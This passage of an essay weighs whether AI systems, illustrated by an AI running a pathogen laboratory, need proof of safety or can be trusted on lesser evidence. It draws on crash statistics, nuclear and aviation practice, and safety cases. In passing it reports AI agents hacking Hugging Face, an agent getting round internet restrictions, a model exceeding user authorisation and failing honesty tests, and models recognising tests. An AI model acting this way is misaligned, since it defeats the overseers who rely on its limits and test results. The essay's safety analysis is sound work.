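A test can expose a wrong specification for the same reason. Anyone who ran the program that returned |a| + |b| would soon notice that its answers were wrong, even though its proof was valid. Testers found bugs in the verified distributed systems and in Lean's runtime in much the same way, by comparing what a program did with what people wanted rather than with its specification.

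Failures are also much more informative than successes, because one genuine failure proves that the AI is imperfect, while five thousand clean runs still leave some doubt that it is perfect. Koopman builds on this by attaching a measurement and a threshold to each claim in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the engineers must revise their argument. They have to keep measuring for this to work after the system enters service, when it meets conditions they did not foresee.

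Testing can be enough when the required reliability is modest. If a system completes about 3,000 representative runs without failing, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs. That would be far too unreliable for an airliner's controls, but people do many jobs less reliably. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human error is common enough for a moderately dependable machine to reduce the risk.

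The owner can even test some of her defences against pathogens without making one. Suppose engineers have proved that the DNA synthesiser's software refuses every sequence on a forbidden list. She can add a harmless sequence to the list and have the AI order it. If the machine makes the DNA, that single order has revealed a fault the proof did not cover, perhaps an old copy of the list or a loose connection. If it refuses, she has learned only that it refused that sequence on that day with that version of the software.

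## How people are trusted without certainty

If the owner decided against the AI, she would have to hire a biologist, and no biologist could meet the standard of certainty either. Nobody has proved that a surgeon will never harm a patient, or shown by testing that a pilot fails at most once in a billion hours. People still trust such strangers with their lives, and they are usually right to. Only some of their reasons would also support relying on an AI.

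### Records and base rates

Most of our confidence in experienced pilots and surgeons must come from something other than their track records. An airline pilot may have flown 20,000 hours without an accident. By the rule of three, we can then be 95% confident only that the pilot's accident rate is below about one in 6,700 hours, a rate no passenger would accept. If a surgeon has performed 300 operations without a death, we can be 95% confident only that she loses fewer than about one patient in a hundred.

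Much of people's trust in one another comes from base rates, the rates at which failures happen in a whole group. Airlines have employed many thousands of pilots with similar training, and investigators count the crashes. A newly qualified pilot has almost no record of her own, but passengers can rely on the group's record because people who have passed the same training and medical checks tend to differ only within a fairly well-known range.

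The laboratory AI has no comparable group. Earlier versions of the same model are the obvious candidates, but a new version may differ from them in ways that nobody has measured.

An AI, however, can build up a record much faster than a person can. A thousand copies of one version can match the pilot's 20,000 hours in less than a day. Testers can run a model 3,000 times on the same simulated equipment failure and count how often the model makes a mistake. A biologist repeating the simulation for the tenth time would mostly be relying on memories of the first nine. These runs are good evidence only if the model doesn't recognise the simulation as a test.

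A track record also stays relevant longer if its subject does not change. Surgeons age, pilots get tired, and either may start drinking. A model's parameters stay the same until someone replaces them, but the owner may give the same model new instructions or equipment that its record does not cover.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driving is one of the few jobs in which human and machine records can be compared directly. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, released an independent study that had not yet been peer reviewed. The study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas.

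Teoh and his colleagues counted involvement in any crash serious enough for someone to report to the police, whoever was at fault. This was difficult because people fail to report around half of all crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), while companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 and counted every "maybe" as a "yes", which if anything made the cars look worse. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the 159.

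| Area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes and means very little. The overall difference is much more reliable, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75% lower. People drove far more in Los Angeles than Waymo did, but weighting the human rates by where Waymo's cars drove leaves the overall human rate at 3.84 and the difference at 67%.

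Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than the human rate. Part of this gap is not due to better driving, because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside to injure.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars, so it is not evidence about the cars' later failures there. It is also little evidence about deaths. None of the driverless cars was in a fatal crash, but at the human rate only about one would be expected in 50 million miles. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a machine can beat it without driving as well as a careful person.

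Estimates of how much safer the cars are also depend heavily on which human drivers the researchers choose for comparison. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries over its 271.3 million miles. For San Francisco, the company uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues make no allowance for unreported crashes, and their figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Both choices are defensible, and Waymo's cars do better than people on either, but one human rate is about five times the other.

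Studies using other methods have found similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability* describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. A peer-reviewed study of about 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo's own researchers carried out both studies, which makes the IIHS comparison more valuable, though it also relies on Waymo's mileage figures. Other companies do not publish enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates, so these results cover only Waymo's cars.

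Waymo's cars are a good case for relying on a machine without certainty, because they repeat the same task millions of times, most of their failures are visible, and each failure usually harms few people. The laboratory AI has none of these advantages when it works with pathogens.

### Motives, stakes and sanctions

Passengers also have reason to rely on a pilot because she is in the aircraft with them. They know how strongly they want to live, and they infer that she wants to live too.

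The inference is very reliable, but it sometimes fails. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The captain might have stopped him, but couldn't get through the door because it had been strengthened to keep hijackers out.

We may also understand other people less well than we think. Judges, recruiters and doctors often make decisions without explaining them, and three experiments in Bonezzi (2022) suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The British Psychological Society quotes the researchers as describing humans as decision-makers "that we delude ourselves to understand". People can misunderstand even themselves, as did the shoppers who could not say why they had chosen a pair of stockings.

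The owner needs to know that a biologist does not want to start an epidemic, but she doesn't need to know why he prefers one experiment to another. Almost nobody wants to start an epidemic, and she can be confident that he doesn't because of what they share, including bodies that can fall ill and family or friends who can too. She cannot make the same inference about an AI. If it writes that it would hate to cause an epidemic, it may have learned to write such sentences from human text, regardless of what drives its behaviour.

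We also rely on people because they fear punishment. A surgeon who negligently harms patients can lose her licence and, in serious cases, go to prison. The law does not treat a driverless car as a person, so nobody can take it to court for criminal negligence, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) points out. A penalty would deter an AI only if the AI cared about the penalty and expected to be caught, and its owner has no good evidence of either.

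Sanctions can still bind the company that makes the AI. In 2023 one of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The incident damaged public confidence badly enough to shut down Cruise's driverless programme, according to Teoh and colleagues. Other developers have good reason to avoid a similar outcome, but they may not know how to make their AI safe. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company much less when the possible damage exceeds everything it owns, as it would in an epidemic.

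Suspending a surgeon also protects patients whatever her motives, because she can no longer operate. Switching off an AI gives the same protection, provided that its owner notices the problem in time and the AI cannot prevent the shutdown.

### Two people and a nuclear weapon

Institutions that handle very dangerous things do not rely on good motives alone. The US Department of Defense screens and monitors people who work with nuclear weapons under its Personnel Reliability Program. The department's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out rules meant to keep the nuclear deterrent safe and secure. The Department of the Air Force applies its version to civilians, contractors and uniformed staff. The programme later spread to work with chemical and biological weapons, according to Surf Wiki's *Personnel Reliability Program*, so it covers some people whose jobs carry the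 danger that worries the laboratory's owner.

A certifying official decides whether each person may do this work. ClearanceJobs (2025) lists grounds for permanent removal, including a severe substance use disorder, the loss of a security clearance, and the official's loss of confidence in the person's reliability. The official can also suspend someone while doctors or investigators look into a concern, such as suspected suicidal behaviour. A suspension lasts up to three months, and the official can extend it to a year.

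The programme does not require certainty that an officer is reliable before he starts, and doubts about him are grounds for taking him off duty without proof that he is dangerous. It also keeps checking officers because their reliability can change within months.

The US Department of Energy ran a similar scheme for its sensitive posts. *Personnel Security Assurance Program* covers removals from the scheme between 1992 and 2000. Generally, fewer than 5% of each year's removals were due to conduct that cast doubt on someone's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most were for administrative reasons, such as retirement, late paperwork or a change in the person's job.

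That percentage is a share of removals, not of staff, so it doesn't give the proportion of staff who were unreliable. It also counts only people whose conduct somebody noticed, so a low figure could mean that screening worked well or that monitoring missed problems.

The two-person rule protects against the people whom screening misses. Whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, at least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

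As an invented example, suppose that one officer in 10,000 would try to misuse a weapon in a given year. Under a two-person rule, if his partner always pays attention and is no more likely than anyone else to join in, the chance of misuse falls to one in 100 million, which is 10,000 times lower. If the partner misses one attempt in ten, the chance is about one in 100,000. The rule then makes misuse only about ten times less likely, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from inattention.

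If the two officers were copies of one AI model, whatever led the first copy to misbehave, such as a flaw in its training or a cleverly worded instruction, would probably affect the second as well. If the second copy joins in nine times out of ten, and misses one in ten of the other attempts, the chance of a successful attempt is about one in 11,000, so the second copy adds almost no protection. The owner would do better to pair her AI with a person, or with a simple device that refuses to make listed DNA sequences.

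Waymo's cars can share a fault. In April 2026 an empty one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). When a human driver misjudges a flood, we learn little about other drivers.

A repair can also be sent to every copy at once. Waymo had sent every affected car an interim update by the end of the day of the flood, whereas no airline could retrain all its pilots in a day. But a fast repair may be incomplete. Motor1 reported that the company recalled 3,871 cars in June after its cars drove onto closed stretches of freeway in at least 13 incidents. On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company had recalled all 4,488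 of its cars, partly because they had entered closed freeway lanes.

Limits on what one agent can do alone carry over to AI better than the other grounds for relying on people, because they work whatever the agent wants. When such a limit requires a second agent's approval, that agent must be different enough from the first to refuse when it should.

### Is it a double standard?

People accept so much uncertainty about surgeons and nuclear officers that demanding certainty from AI alone can look inconsistent. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019) made a similar argument about transparency in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They reviewed evidence that much human decision-making is also hard to see into. They worried that automated decisions face an unrealistically high standard, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can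 be.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the double standard argument, which he reduces to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. A similar argument about safety would claim that our evidence is at least as good for the safety of AI as for the safety of people, so it is a mistake to ask for more.

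The safety version is persuasive for driverless cars. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road-safety officials, complained that people had expected these cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes thousands of deaths (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). Schneier quotes an author who objects that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as driverless cars have caused. Several of Schneier's readers answered that a trial stops when patients do worse with the drug than without it, not whenever a patient dies.

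The readers are right about the comparison, because people would drive instead if the driverless cars were kept off the road. At the rates in the IIHS study, there would be about 2.8 fewer reportable crashes for every million miles driven by Waymo's cars instead of by people, so waiting for certainty would lead to more injuries.

The argument's first premise fails for the laboratory because nobody has a record of how often AIs and biologists make pathogens by mistake. The owner also lacks, for the AI, the base rates and familiar motives that support her confidence in a biologist. She can apply the same standard to both and still ask for more evidence about the AI. Suppose she requires odds of a million to one, or 60 dB. If what she knows about biologists in general already gives her 50 dB, a candidate's references need to supply only 10 dB. If she starts at 10 dB with the AI, she needs another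 50 dB of evidence.

The second premise is also doubtful. Even if the evidence about an AI were as good as the evidence about a person, better evidence might be easy to get, because engineers can run a model thousands of times and examine its internal activity. No employer can do that with a biologist. Günther and Kasirzadeh likewise argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations call for higher standards of transparency from algorithms than from people.

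People who want a stricter standard for AI can also point to its scale, its speed and what is at stake. Scale matters mainly because copies fail together. If each of a thousand biologists independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of releasing a pathogen, they will cause about one release every ten years. If a thousand copies of one AI share a fault with the same chance of appearing, the average number of releases is the same, but they all happen at once. The average matters most for ordinary car crashes, but a thousand outbreaks in one week would be far worse than a thousand spread over 10,000 years, because hospitals can cope with one at a time.

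Even minor failures can cause harm when many machines fail at once. A single robotaxi that stops in the road is a nuisance, but when robotaxis across San Francisco halted during power cuts in December 2025, they caused gridlock, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026).

Speed weakens the arrangements people use to watch one another. An official can take months to look into a doubt about an officer, and an officer can see his partner reach for the wrong switch. Nobody has time to react to an AI that places hundreds of orders a minute. The owner can deal with much of this problem by slowing the AI at the dangerous steps, for example by making the synthesiser wait for a person to approve each new sequence.

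The evidence needed to trust a person, like the evidence needed to trust a machine, depends on what is at stake. A driver takes one test, while an officer with access to nuclear weapons faces repeated checks and may not work alone. It is therefore not a double standard to ask for more evidence when the possible harm is greater, as long as the owner would ask the same of a biologist who could do as much harm. But the United States does not require certainty even about the officers it trusts with nuclear weapons.

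A defender of the certainty-based standard could answer that somebody has to guard the country's weapons, whereas nobody has to hand a laboratory to an AI. That is a good answer if the AI would do dangerous work that nobody does now. But if a biologist would otherwise do the same work, turning down the AI still leaves the owner with some risk that the biologist will make a pathogen.

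## How the sources combine, and whether less than certainty is enough

The laboratory's owner could have a proof about the DNA synthesiser's software, a physical barrier around the building, thousands of clean trial runs, and a rule that a person must approve each new sequence. None of these makes her certain, but together they may give her enough confidence to act. She can't work out how much confidence they give her together by treating them as independent, because one mistake may undermine several of them.

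### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose an engineer's report puts the chance that the AI makes a pathogen this year at one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that the owner should not adopt this figure as her own credence. It is the chance of disaster if the engineer's argument is sound, and the argument may contain a flaw nobody has noticed.

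Write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X | A), which is one in a billion in the example that Ord and colleagues use. They suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report. A better design that cut P(X | A) to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

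A proof that the disaster is impossible makes P(X | A) zero. This removes the first term and leaves the second as it was.

It is hard to know how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. Biomedical papers are at best a rough guide to how often engineering arguments are flawed, but few people would claim that their own arguments fail only once in a billion times.

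One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as well as raise it. That is true of moderate estimates, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster and the two risks cancel out. The owner can't use this reply, because a DNA synthesiser could plausibly cause an epidemic.

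In the 1990s, physicists estimated that RHIC, a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, had a chance below two in a billion per year of producing a form of matter that could consume the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, though a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk from colliders even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

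### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues suggest looking for flaws separately in an argument's theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of a flaw in its theory. Nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error. One program produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

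An argument that an AI is "proved" safe has the same structure. Its theory is the physics and biology on which the engineers relied. Its model includes the world model, the specification and the assumption that both fit the real laboratory. Its calculation is the proof, together with the checker that accepted it. Theory and model don't have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the purpose. If T, M and C mean that the theory and model are adequate and the calculation is correct, then

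P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

This treats errors in calculation as independent of the other two.

Suppose the owner is 99.9% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model and 99.99% sure of the calculation. These numbers are only illustrative, but the model deserves the lowest, because wrong specifications and unstated assumptions caused many of the failures in proved software. Multiplying them gives

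P(A) = 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.949.

The argument therefore has about a 5.1% chance of being flawed. If it is sound, the AI makes no pathogen. If a flaw leads to a pathogen one time in ten, then

P(X) = 0.1 × 0.051 ≈ 0.005.

The risk is about 0.5%, some 5,000 times the owner's target of one in a million.

Nearly all of the risk comes from the model. If she became certain of the calculation, the risk would fall by only about 0.001 percentage points, and if she became certain of the theory, it would fall by about 0.01 percentage points. If she became certain of the model, it would fall to about 0.01%, more than forty times lower. Better proof checkers therefore improve the part of the argument that was already the most secure.

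### Adding a second argument

Suppose the owner also has an argument from the AI's test record, which has a 10% chance of being flawed. If its flaws are independent of those in the proof, the chance that both arguments are flawed is 0.051 × 0.1, or about 0.5%. If a pathogen results in one in ten of those cases, the risk is about 0.05%. Adding the second argument cuts the risk to a tenth, even though it is about twice as likely to be flawed as the first.

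The gain nearly vanishes if both arguments rely on the same world model. Suppose the engineers tested the AI in a simulator built from the world model in the proof. If the world model leaves out one way to make a pathogen, so does the simulator. The proof's 5% chance of a flaw then makes up half of the test argument's 10% chance. The chance that both arguments are flawed is just over 5%, and the risk is 0.50%, compared with 0.51% for the proof alone.

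The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider combined several arguments in a better way. Some people feared that the collider would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to Ord and colleagues, a 2008 safety study first argued that such a black hole would decay rapidly, as several physical theories predict. If it did not, it could be dangerous even though natural ones had not been, but only if it lost its electric charge quickly, which current physics suggests it would not do. If it did lose its charge quickly, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument matters only if the earlier ones fail, and the last relies on observations of stars that the first does not need.

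### Safety cases

Engineers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, which has to show that a system is "acceptably safe", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The word "acceptably" allows for some remaining risk. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), industries from rail and nuclear power to medicine use safety cases, often with a diagram that links each claim to its evidence. All the standard diagrams build on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on inductive argument, in which evidence supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it.

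Part of a safety case for the laboratory might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list | A machine-checked proof, and test orders for a harmless sequence that is not on the list | A technician installs an old version of the software |
| No approved sequence is dangerous | Biologists' experience with each one | Two harmless sequences become dangerous when combined |
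| Air cannot carry a microbe out of the laboratory | Air flows towards lower pressure, and gauges show that the pressure inside is lower than outside | The AI controls the fans |
| The AI rarely tries to make anything dangerous | 3,000 clean trial runs | The AI recognised the trials as tests |

The synthesiser is safe only if the first two claims are both true. If the owner is 99% sure of the first and, given that, 95% sure of the second, she can be only about 94% sure of both. The airflow is a separate barrier in case the synthesiser makes something dangerous. If the airflow has a 10% chance of failing, independent of whether the synthesiser is safe, the chance that both protections fail is about 0.6%. The case gets weaker with each additional claim that must be true and stronger with each additional independent barrier.

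### What a second line of argument really adds

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how much confidence an extra line of argument, or "leg", adds. A British defence standard had suggested supporting claims about critical software with a logical proof as one leg and statistical testing as the other. Littlewood and Wright modelled the beliefs of an expert judging whether a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

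Their expert has doubts about the specification behind the proof and about the oracle, which decides whether each test result is correct. These doubts are likely to be correlated, because if the people who wrote the specification misunderstood what the system was for, the people who wrote the oracle may have too.

In one example, the expert had 12% doubt about the claim after the proof alone and 12% after the tests alone. With both, the doubt fell to 4.5%. This is a substantial gain, but multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%.

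Another example shows how much depends on the connection between the legs. The expert starts with 20% doubt about the specification, and the system then passes both the proof and 4,602 tests. The same evidence leaves about 0.02% doubt about the system if the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong, but nearly 10% if the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is wrong.

Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which adding favourable evidence reduced confidence. The expert began 80% confident. A successful proof alone would have raised this to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone to 99.96%. With both, the expert was only 96.7% confident. Their model assumes, pessimistically, that any system will pass a check against a wrong specification. Passing therefore raises the expert's probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.03% to nearly 4%. If the specification is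 wrong, the oracle probably is too, so the clean tests become much weaker evidence.

They doubted that real experts would hold all the beliefs in this example, and their results don't show how often the effect happens in practice. In their model, clean tests can never reduce confidence in the claim that a system is perfect. But the owner should still ask whether her AI passes every check because it is safe or because all the checks share a mistake.

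### How aviation handles one in a billion

The rule of three shows that nobody can test an aircraft system for long enough to establish that it fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Regulators approve new airliners anyway, and flying is very safe.

European guidance bases the target on past accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in ten million flight hours from all systems together. They assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of the limit.

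Engineers show that a design meets the target by measuring how often individual parts fail and calculating the chance that several fail together. If three independent hydraulic systems each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a trillion. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

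The calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, so engineers look separately for events that could disable several at once. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 burst over Iowa. The damage disabled all three hydraulic systems, and more than 100 people died.

Software does not wear out as a pump does, and the standards do not assign it a failure rate. If a software error could be catastrophic, they require the strictest level of development care. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, test the code thoroughly and have other people check much of the work. Manufacturers may also use different designs side by side. The Airbus A320, for example, has two types of flight control computer with different processors and software, and a mechanical backup for some of the controls.

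None of this shows that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The figure is a design target, which engineers support with measurements of parts, a careful process and long experience of similar aircraft. The argument can also rest on a wrong model. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would correct unwanted movements by an automatic control system within seconds. The system relied on one sensor at a time. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and authorities grounded the aircraft worldwide until Boeing changed it.

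The owner can copy the rule against single failures by making sure that no one mistake, including one by the AI, is enough to release a pathogen. The calculation is harder to copy because a neural network has no parts with known failure rates. She also can't count on being able to learn of her mistakes from a disaster, as the aviation industry has sometimes had to.

### What AI developers require of themselves

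AI developers do not promise certainty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these policies as protocols for keeping the risks of leading models at an acceptable level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with dangerous capabilities. Neither phrase contains a number, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has met its own standard.

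In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions, on hold. Meanwhile, the company used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, much as the EBR-II team first tested its reactor at reduced power.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Ideally, this would be a full safety case. The company calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

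Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case for a training run and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run would pause automatically if nobody responded to an urgent alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set limits beyond which training must stop. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not set a standard for when a model is safe enough to release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure that the plan would be enough but thought it would be a vast improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full.

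OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and then to public release. The company said it could not yet fully rely on alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as people intend, so it trained its frontier models without live internet access and had its strongest models try to break out. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which thezvi reports had done worse than its predecessor in honesty tests and had gone beyond what users had authorised. Evidence that fell short of the company's standard therefore stopped a release, even though the standard has no published number.

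InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a further proposal, made in December by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They want common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and these limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They leave open who would enforce the limits.

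Anthropic states its risk judgements in words. In a 2025 report on whether its own models might sabotage people's work, it judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, the company asks Claude to be an AI that people can rightly trust on the evidence they have. Even if Claude knew that a forbidden action would do good, people without its evidence could not tell that action from a harmful one. This aim is close to justified confidence, because a safe AI would fail to meet it if nobody had good reason to think it was safe.

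### Whether an adversary makes proof necessary

Tegmark and Omohundro have a good reason to think these standards are too weak, because a clever adversary can fake other kinds of evidence. In the formula for P(X), P(X | not A) may be small for an ordinary accident, because something has to happen that exposes the flaw in the argument, but an adversary searches for the flaw. If the AI were hostile and certain to exploit any flaw, P(X | not A) would rise from 0.1 to 1, and the owner's risk from 0.5% to about 5%.

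This is a strong argument for proof wherever engineers can describe a system completely. But an adversary can also exploit a mistake in the proof's model, which makes finding modelling errors more important. The argument therefore does not show that a proof would be enough.

In a 2019 online discussion among AI safety researchers, one who doubted that proof was necessary agreed that in computer security only proof seems to give confidence against an adversary. This researcher hoped instead to become confident that an AI would not become an adversary. An AI that learns would have to learn at some point that working against people was worthwhile, and people could notice this. Smaller failures would also come before catastrophic ones, giving engineers a chance to fix the cause.

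Another participant replied that an AI may pursue something close to what people want while its abilities are limited, and depart from it only once capable enough to find loopholes. The first researcher conceded that the argument from warning signs could not give more than 99% confidence.

Events in 2026 support both sides. The attack on Hugging Face was a failure that people survived, and it led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. In September, however, an agent still found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot.

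Tegmark and Omohundro would accept a machine-checked proof of safety or, for some purposes, a proof that the probability of harm is low enough. The doubter would accept several kinds of evidence that the AI is not working against people, unless the decision required extreme confidence.

### Proofs as signs of understanding

Another researcher in the 2019 discussion wanted proofs for a different reason. This researcher thought that proofs do little to make a system safe, but that people who can prove nothing important about a system probably don't understand it well enough to predict what it will do. In every branch of engineering this researcher had studied, confidence comes first from understanding the design, and testing checks for slips such as mixed-up units. Engineers who understand a beam can make it twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows how to build a comparable safety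 margin into an AI.

The comparison fits the EBR-II reactor, whose designers predicted its behaviour before they switched off the pumps. But understanding is not always necessary. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. They could rely on experience because aspirin affects people in much the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. Experience is a less reliable guide to an AI that may behave differently in tests, or that changes with every version.

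People who hold this view do not need a direct proof that an AI will do good. One participant would accept a small set of assumptions, each very likely to be true, that together rule out catastrophe, and these might include mathematical limits on the errors a learning system can make. Another pointed out that any formal definition of "beneficial" would need informal checking. The best evidence for the definition would be that many competent people had tried and failed to find a flaw in it, and they could check the AI's design in the same way.

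### Rejecting the standard without accepting the risk

Someone can reject the demand for certainty and still think that developers should stop. Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It page states that proof of how a superintelligence will behave is probably impossible even in principle, and that demanding it would probably not be worthwhile. They approve of society taking justified risks, but they think that building a superintelligence with present methods would predictably kill everyone. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where it would be odd to discuss the quality of the seat belts.

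If they are right, the difference between 99.99% confidence and certainty doesn't matter yet, because nobody is close to either. The page gives no numerical threshold. They think scientists lack the ability to build a vastly superhuman AI that is friendly, and they would presumably want good evidence that scientists had acquired it. Their forecast is about superintelligence and depends on further claims about how AI systems acquire goals, so the owner can't use it to judge how risky her laboratory AI is. But it does show that refuting the certainty-based standard gives no reason to think a particular AI is safe enough.

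### How much confidence the stakes require

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes the confidence a decision requires from the confidence an argument provides. People who think the required confidence should depend on the stakes can point out that we routinely act without certainty, as when a traveller boards a flight without proof that it will arrive. In the 2019 discussion, someone objected that nobody knows which principles justify such everyday confidence, so it may not extend to advanced AI. The base rate of safe arrivals largely answers this objection for flights, but there is no base rate for the laboratory AI.

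Suppose that the AI's research would save 100 lives a year and that a pathogen would kill ten million people. If the owner simply compares expected deaths, she should accept the AI only if the chance of a pathogen is below

100 / 10,000,000 = 1 in 100,000 per year.

If a biologist doing the same work would save 90 lives a year, the AI would save only ten more. Choosing the AI is then justified only if it adds less than one in a million to the annual risk of using the biologist.

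This calculation may be too generous to the AI. The people an epidemic would kill have not agreed to the risk, and many of them would gain nothing from the research. Some philosophers also think people should be more cautious about very large losses than expected deaths imply. Ord and colleagues point out that on either view, the risk is at least as bad as the expected loss.

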